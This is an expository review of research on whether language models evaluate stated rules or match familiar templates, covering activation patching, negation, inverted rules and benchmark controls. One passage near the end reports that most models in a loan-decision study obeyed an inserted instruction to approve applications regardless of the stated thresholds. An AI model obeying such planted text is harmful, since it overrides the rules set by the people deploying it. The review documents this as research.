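Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, used patching to test whether models evaluate a supplied rule's condition before they produce an output. Their main rule is "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". Each prompt contains the rule, eight worked examples and a new number, and the model completes it with one word. They tested Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B on the same 250 items in English, Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Tamil and Sinhala, keeping the answer words in English.

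Under this rule a false condition always leads to "cat", so a patch that changes "dog" to "cat" could have copied either the judgement that the condition is false or the word "cat". To tell these apart, the researchers added a swapped rule, which outputs "cat" if the number is greater than 5 and "dog" otherwise. Each patch in the table is applied to a run with the original rule and a number above 5, which the model answers with "dog" without a patch.

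| Donor prompt | Donor's condition | Donor's answer | Result if the patch copies the truth value | Result if it copies the answer word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome donor: original rule, number at most 5 | false | cat | cat | cat |
| Mapping donor: swapped rule, number above 5 | true | cat | dog | cat |
| Null donor: swapped rule, number at most 5 | false | dog | cat | dog |

The most surprising prediction is for the null donor. Copying a truth value from one prompt to the other should produce "cat", even though the answer to both prompts is "dog".

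That is what happened in Gemma-3-4B's middle layers. On the English prompts, at layer 22 of 34, the outcome donor changed 100% of answers, the null donor changed nearly all and the mapping donor changed none. At layer 23, the mapping donor changed 99% and the null donor changed none. The last token's activations therefore seem to carry the truth value up to layer 22 and the answer word from layer 23.

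Across all 18 combinations of model and language, the outcome donor changed 96% to 100% of answers at the selected layer, and the mapping donor changed at most 2%. Seventeen combinations met a standard the researchers had set in advance. Qwen3-8B in Tamil narrowly missed it at the selected layer, where the null donor changed 57% of answers instead of the required 60%, but passed at a nearby layer.

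The control interventions make it unlikely that the answers changed because of accidental disruption. In the main English test, patching in activations from an unrelated prompt with the same answer changed about 4% of answers, and patching in random numbers changed about 2%. A change counted only if the two permitted words kept at least 30% of the probability, which excluded patches that scrambled the output. The researchers also used only items that the model answered correctly in all four versions, so the results describe successful rule-following.

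### What carried over to other rules

Thavarasa and Sukumar repeated the English test on Gemma-3-4B with pairs of policy words as the answers ("block" and "allow", "flag" and "approve"). The model answered 98.4% of these prompts correctly, and 96.4% when the answers were longer, such as "snow leopard" and "tree frog". In both tests the outcome donor changed 99% of answers at one layer, while the mapping donor changed 0% and 2%. The paper compares the policy words to real instructions such as flagging orders above a limit, but the condition was still whether a number exceeded 5.

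The evidence for other conditions is weaker. The researchers tried thresholds of 3 and 7, membership of the set {2, 3, 5, 7}, and whether a letter is a vowel. The outcome donor reached 100% for each, but it changes both the truth value and the answer word, and they used no mapping donor. For thresholds of 3 and 7, their procedure selected layers 27 and 29, where the main rule's activations already carry the answer word. Every condition reached at least 97% from layer 21 onwards, which is more encouraging because layer 21 comes before the main rule's activations switch to carrying the answer word.

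The output stage did not carry over to new words. The researchers trained a program to find a small part of the activations that switches "dog" and "cat". Swapping that part worked on every new English prompt and, in Gemma-3-4B, on at least 97% of prompts in Tamil and Chinese. It worked on at most 1.3% of prompts that used "fox" and "owl", and training on two pairs of words at once did not help. The output stage therefore seems tied to particular words, although the search covered only certain layers and fairly simple patterns.

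### A truth value or just the number?

The null donor's results suggest models compute a reusable truth value, since a "false" computed under the swapped rule also works under the original rule. But the results would look the same if the patch transferred the number instead. Later layers could then compare it with 5, or copy the output from worked examples with similar numbers, without using the written rule. *Position* (2025) warns that such copying can produce valid-looking conclusions by coincidence.

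Thavarasa and Sukumar offer two arguments against this. Patching at the number's own position no longer affects the answer by layer 20, so the model has stopped using information from that position. Changing the activations only along the direction they associate with truth produced 67% of the full effect, compared with 3% for a random direction. However, the model could have moved the number itself to the last token, and the "truth" direction could partly distinguish large numbers from small ones.

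A patch between prompts with different thresholds would be a better test, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not run it. The condition could be "6 is greater than 5" in the receiving prompt and "6 is greater than 7" in the donor, which inverts the truth value by changing only the rule. Since both prompts use the number 6, the answer would change if the patch copied the truth value but not if it copied only the number. Removing the worked examples as well would show whether the truth value comes from the written rule.

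The results still most naturally suggest that these models compute a truth value for a simple rule they are given, then use it to choose a word. The experiment can't show whether they do this when a familiar association favors a different word, because numbers above 5 aren't usually associated with dogs.

### Longer rules and close comparisons

Other studies have found similar stages in more complex problems. *A Implies B* (2024) gives models problems with two rules, such as "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and asks for the truth value of one conclusion. In Mistral-7B and two Gemma 2 models, it finds separate groups of *attention heads*, the components that move information between tokens. These groups locate the relevant rule, move its information, process the facts and choose the answer.

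Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, covered 11 kinds of logical rule, including De Morgan's laws. The facts mattered most in early layers, the logical expression in middle layers and the question in late layers, even when the expression came before the facts in the prompt. But the analysis includes only pairs in which the model answered both versions of a problem correctly. With the facts first, the Qwen models did this for about 76% of pairs, Llama for 38% and Mistral for 35%. Guessing would get both right 25% of the time, so Llama and Mistral probably got some of their pairs right by chance.

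Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) studied longer rule sets in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, using models that reason in writing from 8 to 18 facts and rules. About 3% of attention heads controlled each decision about which fact or rule to use next. The heads that read the facts and rules were more spread out, so a long rule may not have one convenient place to patch.

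Finding a judgement inside a model also doesn't show that the model reached it by a sound method. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models which of two quantities is larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. Accuracy fell sharply when the quantities were close. For metric lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the true difference explained only 2% of the variation in Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences. Two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76%. Changing the activations for these cues also steered the answers better than changing those for the converted lengths.

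This conflicts most clearly with the idea that models evaluate conditions properly, though the task differs from the one in *Test, then Route*. The models had to convert units and answer without written reasoning. The result still suggests that a model could form a definite truth value for "above 80°F" from a Celsius reading and get it wrong. Even without units, *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) found that probes were less accurate at identifying the larger of two numbers when the numbers were close.

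### How an old answer survives

Thimmaiah and colleagues found that many models revert to the ordinary meanings of operators when those meanings are swapped, but they measured only the final values. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, measured the same kind of conflict inside models. A prompt might define "doctor" as "forest" and then ask for a word related to "doctor", so that "forest" competes with "hospital". All 11 models preferred "forest" less strongly when the prompt redefined "doctor" than when it defined a neutral word as "forest". A weaker preference often doesn't change the answer, and in the paper's main example "forest" remained far ahead.

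Wang then gave five small models prompts that defined words as their opposites, and patched in activations from the neutral version. Patching the defined word, its new meaning and its later use together restored between 92% and 106% of the lost preference. The new meaning was the same word in both prompts, but the patch was less effective when the activations for that word came from another item. The familiar word had therefore disturbed how the model represented the new meaning, as well as strengthening the competing answer.

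Studies of negation point to a later stage. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", each with a correct and an incorrect continuation. The models preferred the correct one in only 45% to 58% of cases. Adding the negation moved their preferences in the right direction 95% to 98% of the time, but a small shift doesn't mean that the model had reached the right answer. Switching off attention in the later layers raised accuracy to between 64% and 69%, which suggests that those layers were restoring the familiar answer. The researchers chose the best starting layer for each model after seeing the results, so the gain may be somewhat exaggerated.

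Newer models still sometimes repeat their original answer when a question is negated. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When the models had correctly answered the version without "not", Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer in about 40% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. In the open models they examined internally, the negation weakened support for the original answer, but sometimes not enough to change it. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been confident in it. These questions test general knowledge and sound odd, so the results are only indirect evidence of how models handle rules they are given.

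### Patching an inverted rule

The closest published combination of inversion and patching, *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026), uses computer code. The researchers changed what short Python functions do but kept their names and comments. Four open models correctly predicted the original functions' outputs 73% to 89% of the time and the altered functions' outputs 33% to 44% of the time. Each pair of functions had to cause a conflict in at least one model to be included, so the failure rates are probably higher than they would be for unselected pairs.

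Patching traced the edit's influence from the changed code to a few tokens in the middle layers, and then to the last token. This doesn't show whether a failing model had computed the correct result before giving the wrong one.

Adding swapped outputs would help to answer that question. Suppose the inverted rule is "If the temperature is at most 80, answer inspect, otherwise answer wait." The reading is 85, and the model wrongly answers "inspect". The tester first uses prompts that the model answers correctly to find the layers that carry the truth value, including a check that it transfers between different thresholds. The tester then copies the failing run's activations at those layers into two prompts that use the original condition, "above 80", and the same reading of 85:

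| What the failing run carries | Recipient: "inspect" if true, otherwise "wait" | Recipient: "wait" if true, otherwise "inspect" | Likely source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "False", the correct judgement | Changes to "wait" | Changes to "inspect" | A later stage |
| "True", the wrong judgement | Stays "inspect" | Stays "wait" | The condition check |
| The word "inspect" | Stays "inspect" | Changes to "inspect" | Unclear; try earlier layers |

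Because the reading is the same in every prompt, copying the number alone would change nothing. A patch that has no effect would also leave both answers unchanged, so the tester should repeat the procedure with "above 90" as the recipients' condition, which is false at 85 degrees. A copied "true" would then change both answers.

The tester should also patch in the other direction, by copying a correct "false" into the failing run. If the answer changes to "wait", the later layers can use a correct judgement, and the error probably arose in the condition check. If the answer stays "inspect", a later step is probably overriding the judgement, as Zhou and colleagues found with negation.

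Outsiders can't run this test on models such as Claude Opus 4.6, whose weights are not public. The test must also change for models that reason in writing, because they may judge the condition only after writing several sentences. The tester could patch these models after they write "85 is at most 80 is", just before they write "true" or "false".

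## Ruling out other explanations of a failure or a pass

A model that keeps its old answer after an inversion, or loses the right one after a rewording, may be matching templates. It may also have failed for one of the reasons in this table:

| Other cause of a failure | Control | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing domain knowledge | State the rule in the prompt | Most failures disappear |
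| Invalid answer key | Have experts answer the edited questions without seeing the key | Experts often give the model's "wrong" answers |
| Lost information | Restore any condition, unit or name that the edit dropped | Failures disappear on the repaired questions |
| Bias against an answer option | Make that option right on unedited questions, or ask for free-text answers | The model avoids the option there too, and does better without options |
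| Greater difficulty | Keep the edited logic but move it to an unfamiliar setting | The model fails about as often in the new setting |
| Too little reasoning | Let the model reason in writing | Failures become much rarer |
| Reliance on shared words | Mask words that the question shares with only one option | Accuracy falls, but only on questions that had such words |

A failure can have several causes at once. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), 11 models solved well-known puzzles almost perfectly but did much worse when the puzzles' constraints changed. Prompts that asked for structured reasoning improved their results, but not to the original level, so too little reasoning was only part of the problem.

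Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that more demanding ways of testing the same ability lowered scores, most of all for models with fewer parameters and less training data. A small model's failure is therefore weaker evidence that it lacks the ability if the test also requires, say, a complicated answer format.

### Harder, or only less familiar?

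An inverted question may be harder than the original as well as less familiar. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, separated difficulty from unfamiliarity by making well-known puzzles easier. One puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. In the original puzzle, they can never all become the same colour. The easier version has 15 purple chameleons, so each can meet a yellow one and turn maroon with it, leaving all the chameleons maroon.

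Models that did well on the original puzzles often failed the easy versions and reused steps from the solutions to the harder originals. For 64 of the 97 puzzles, the researchers also moved the easy version to a new setting. In one, chameleons became football fans who change teams. Every model did better in the new setting. If the logic had been too hard, changing the setting should not have helped, so at least some of the failures happened because the easy version resembled the familiar original.

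This comparison works only if the two versions are otherwise alike. Earlier tests compared questions about invented documents with a separate set of factual questions. *MemoReason* (2026) criticises this approach because one set may be harder, and instead builds both versions from the same templates.

Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026), in *LogicSkills*, replaced ordinary words with nonsense words from Lewis Carroll, as in "All raths are uffish." When asked to pick the conclusion that follows from a set of premises, nine models were right 81.1% of the time in English and 82.8% in nonsense, so the meanings of the words made little difference on average.

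Even so, most of the models were poor at a related task, describing a situation where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. GPT-4o scored 87% on picking conclusions but 10% on describing such situations. Rabern and colleagues suspect that models pick conclusions by matching patterns. The models that did poorly may also have reasoned too little, since Qwen3-32B wrote about 7.5 times as much reasoning as the others and scored 97% and 89% on the two tasks.

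### When an edit pushes answers towards one option

Some edits make a model favour one answer regardless of the question. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed all the nouns from pairs of sentences and asked models how the sentences were related. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then gave the same answer to 87% of the pairs in one collection, up from 52%. Measured by ordinary accuracy, it kept only 22% of its advantage over guessing.

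The researchers corrected for this by subtracting each answer's average score across all questions before picking the highest. With this correction, the model kept 49%. The same correction would help in a yes-or-no inversion test if the tester can see the probabilities a model gives to each answer.

### Similar meanings and shared words in DiagnosticIQ

De Silva and colleagues ran several controls. One used *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent texts, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. This control picked the option whose embedding was closest to the question's, without checking any condition. Its macro accuracy was 52.7% on the ordinary four-option questions and 38.9% on the ten-option version, where guessing would give about 10%.

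The researchers report that the method beat 14 of the 29 language models on the ten-option version. By the scores they list, it beat 16 on macro accuracy but only five on micro accuracy, so it did relatively well on kinds of equipment with few questions.

Its success comes partly from how they built the test. They used the same embedding model to pick the dissimilar rules that supply the wrong options, so the right option will often be the closest in meaning.

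Another control used a placeholder to replace words that appear in the conditions and in exactly one option. About 60% of the questions contained such words. Masking them lowered the accuracy of four leading models by an average of 2.1 points, while accuracy on the other questions hardly changed.

The two results are compatible, because the embedding method shows only that similarity *can* answer many questions. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) describes a similar case. Some questions about sentence pairs could be answered from one sentence alone. But when the researchers edited the other sentence to change the answer, models that had seen both often responded to the edit. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and found that some models do rely on only part of the input.

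Masking also leaves some of the similarity that the embedding method uses. For example, an option about a "broken belt" is close in meaning to a condition about a fan that isn't turning, although they share no words. A tester could check how much similarity remains by running the embedding method on the masked questions. If it still scored near 53%, masking would have left most of the similarity in place.

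The three best models beat the embedding method by 19 to 21 points on the ten-option version, so they must be doing something more than it does. The word-masking test didn't include the weaker models that scored below the embedding method, which are the most likely to depend on similarity. Even those models may get different questions right than the embedding method does, and a question-by-question comparison would show whether they do.

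Anyone repeating the masking should not put the same placeholder in both the question and the option, because it would link them just as the original word did.

Another check is to show models the options without the question. *BenchMarker* (2026) flags a question if three models, by majority vote, can answer it this way and the question they infer from the options doesn't match the real one. The second requirement matters because reasoning models sometimes work out the missing question, which isn't a trivial shortcut (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025, *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*).

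A question that passes this check can still contain a shortcut. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) reports that adding one word from the missing sentence was enough to solve 15% of the sentence pairs that had seemed free of shortcuts.

### Missing descriptions and questions that no model answers

De Silva and colleagues take the loss of 8.6 to 10.2 points after removing the equipment description as evidence that models use it.

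However, the deleted field also names the equipment, and in the chiller example, the two remaining readings could describe many machines. Some of the loss therefore comes from questions that no longer contain enough information. Deleting only the explanation and keeping the name would show whether the explanation helps.

When every model fails a question, it is hard to tell whether the models lack knowledge or the answer key is wrong. Every model failed 144 of the 5,180 selection questions. Computer-room air conditioners account for 32 of these, although only 280 questions concern them. De Silva and colleagues attribute the failures to nested, time-dependent conditions and long chains of causes. But they count only 21 conditions and no "or"s across the ten rules for this equipment, which makes these rules some of the simplest in the benchmark. A faulty answer key, or a fact that all the models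 lack, would explain the failures at least as well, and an expert could check the 32 questions in an afternoon.

### Why "and"s and "or"s went with higher accuracy

De Silva and colleagues also used logistic regression to look for features that predict whether Claude Opus 4.6 answers a question correctly. This method estimates how the odds of a right answer change with one feature while the others stay fixed. More logical connectives ("and", "or", "not") multiplied the odds by 2.34, and more arithmetic or comparisons multiplied them by 0.53. The researchers suggest that connectives help structure the model's reasoning.

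They describe these figures as the effect of one extra connective or operation. But the size of the standard errors suggests that they put all the features on a common scale, in which case each figure is the effect of an increase of one standard deviation.

The correlation doesn't establish the scaffolding explanation, because questions with more connectives also differ in other ways. Most connectives add a condition to the rule. With the number of comparisons fixed, the extra conditions must be states such as "Economizer Mode". Each one helps narrow down the fault, so accuracy could rise because the model has more information.

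The kind of equipment may also matter. Rules for air handlers average 5.7 conditions, compared with 2.7 for other equipment. Yet Opus answers 81% of air-handler questions correctly and roughly 73% of the others, perhaps because its training covered air handlers more thoroughly.

The analysis also covers only one model and treats questions from the same rule as independent. Correcting for the dependence between those questions might triple the standard errors, though the association would probably still hold. But the four features together predict very little about which questions Opus gets right (a pseudo-R² of 0.04, where 0 means no improvement over predicting the average).

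A tester could check whether connectives affect a model's accuracy by adding some that carry no new information, as in "the fan is running and the fan is not off". To check the effect of arithmetic, the tester could replace two temperatures with their difference, so that the model doesn't have to subtract. If accuracy changed, the edit would be the likely cause.

### Passing for the wrong reason

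"None of the above" is marked as the correct answer to every inverted question in DiagnosticIQ. A model that chose it whenever the readings looked odd would score 100% on these questions without working out what the readings meant.

A model could pass an inversion test merely because it has learned to distrust altered rules. Control edits that look like inversions but leave the old answer right can detect this. In the valve rule, for example, "above 80" could become "below 90". The comparison has flipped, but a reading of 85 still calls for an inspection, so a model that distrusts altered rules will answer incorrectly.

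Training on inverted examples could create that habit. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) found that riddle-like formatting leads models to use the wrong strategy. It proposes training them on questions that look like one kind of task but require another. It leaves open whether this would work. A higher score after such training would be convincing only if the test used kinds of edits that the training did not include.

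A model may also have seen a published test during training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked for this by writing new questions from Wikipedia text that appeared after 1 September 2026. Volunteers labelled the questions without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept the 368 on which everyone agreed. Some questions imitated the style of a well-known benchmark, and others avoided its tell-tale wording. When the nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the imitations, although they could not have seen either set of questions before.

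The stability therefore came from clues in the benchmark's style, not from remembered answers. Writing new questions doesn't remove such clues if the writer copies the style of an old test.

### When strict evaluation is the wrong standard

Suppose that Anne is either in Stockholm or somewhere in Sweden, and that she is not in Sweden. It follows from the form of the argument that she is in Stockholm. Most people would reject this conclusion because Stockholm is in Sweden.

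*RULEBREAKERS* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2025) contains 12,800 arguments like this one, each paired with a version that changes the country so that the conclusion makes sense. A model gets credit for a pair only if it rejects the first conclusion and accepts the second, which guessing would achieve 25% of the time. To rule out missing knowledge, the researchers removed 20 cities that at least one model had failed to place in the right country.

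Only one of the seven models, Llama 3 8B, scored above 60%. Gemma 2 27B scored 7%, although it accepted every sensible conclusion. The researchers conclude that such models apply logical rules too rigidly.

Whether a model's answer counts as a failure depends on the standard. The prompts ask whether the premises "entail" the conclusion, or whether it "can be deduced" from them. In standard logic the answer is yes for both versions. Adding the fact that Stockholm is in Sweden doesn't change this, because contradictory premises imply everything. By that standard, Gemma would have scored close to 100%. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, also answered in one word without reasoning. The test is best understood as measuring whether a model's default matches ordinary human judgement. A prompt should say whether outside knowledge counts.

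People consider a rule's purpose as well as its wording. Someone who walks in wearing brand-new shoes violates the wording of a rule against shoes, but not its purpose of keeping the floor clean. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes experiments in which both wording and purpose affected people's judgements, and reports that earlier work found models' judgements very similar.

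Models can be stricter than professionals. In *Judge AI* (2026), a GPT model decided a legal case and explained its reasoning. Its explanations mentioned precedent 99% of the time, compared with 61% for human judges. They never mentioned policy, which the judges mentioned 16% of the time. Whether that is a fault depends on how much discretion a judge should have.

Strictness is easier to justify for loan approvals with fixed thresholds. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, asked eight models to make nine decisions about loans, emergency care and grade appeals. In one, the rules require a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant has 672. One version of the prompt adds a moving story of hardship, and another adds a neutral passage of similar length. The correct decision in both versions is to refuse the loan.

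The emotional stories changed approval rates by an average of −0.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.4. The result held when the researchers removed the instructions to ignore such material.

A model that never changed its answer would also pass this test, so Chun and Elkins included cases where a relevant fact changed, such as a credit score of 700. The models gave the correct new decision 82% of the time. Most failures came from two grade appeals that depended on whether the documentation was good enough, which is less clear-cut than a number.

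This is good evidence that the models use the relevant facts and ignore irrelevant emotion. But the rules never changed, so it doesn't show that a model would follow an inverted threshold. The stories also contained no relevant evidence, but a real hardship letter might contain some. The models could also be pressured, since seven of the eight followed an added instruction to approve regardless.

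The researchers contrast their result with much larger framing effects in people, but those figures come from other experiments. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) warns that a comparison is fair only if people and models face similar task demands. People are also an imperfect standard of rule-following. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) notes that human logical reasoning also depends heavily on what a problem is about, and that people who know a rule may not apply it consistently.

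### A worked verdict

Suppose a tester inverts 200 maintenance questions that an invented model first answered correctly, then introduces the controls one at a time. Each row of this table keeps the changes from the rows above it:

| Version of the test | Old answers kept |
|---|---|
| All inverted questions | 96 of 200 (48%) |
| Only questions whose new answer experts confirmed | 60 of 150 (40%) |
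| Equipment names restored where the edit had dropped them | 57 of 150 (38%) |
| Rule stated in the prompt | 36 of 150 (24%) |
| Free-text answers | 33 of 150 (22%) |
| Written reasoning allowed | 24 of 150 (16%) |
| Shared words masked | 24 of 150 (16%) |
| Equipment and faults given invented names | 8 of 150 (5%) |

The initial figure of 48% greatly overstates template matching. Of the 96 old answers, 36 came from questions without a confirmed new answer. Stating the rule removed another 21, so missing knowledge was probably a major cause. Masking shared words made no difference.

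The last step is the most informative because invented names remove the familiar setting but leave the logic unchanged. The number of old answers fell from 24 to 8, and this difference of 16, or 11% of the questions, is the best estimate of template matching. The remaining eight could come from difficulty or chance.

If 20 questions improved and four got worse, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 4% to 17%, or wider if many questions share a rule. The share of the improvement attributed to each cause also depends on the order of the controls. For example, written reasoning might have helped the model recall the missing knowledge, in which case more of the improvement would have been attributed to reasoning if that control had come first.

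The tester also needs to check whether the passes are genuine. Suppose the model has the rule, can reason in writing, and gives the correct new answer to 120 of the 150 questions. Suppose it also gets 144 of 150 right when an edit flips a comparison but leaves the old answer correct. The second result shows that the model is not simply changing its answer whenever a rule looks altered.

This model seems to usually evaluate a rule when the prompt states it and the model can reason before answering, but it falls back on a familiar answer about one time in nine. The test gives weaker evidence about how the model behaves without the rule, because some of the failures that disappeared when the tester supplied the rule may also have been template matching.
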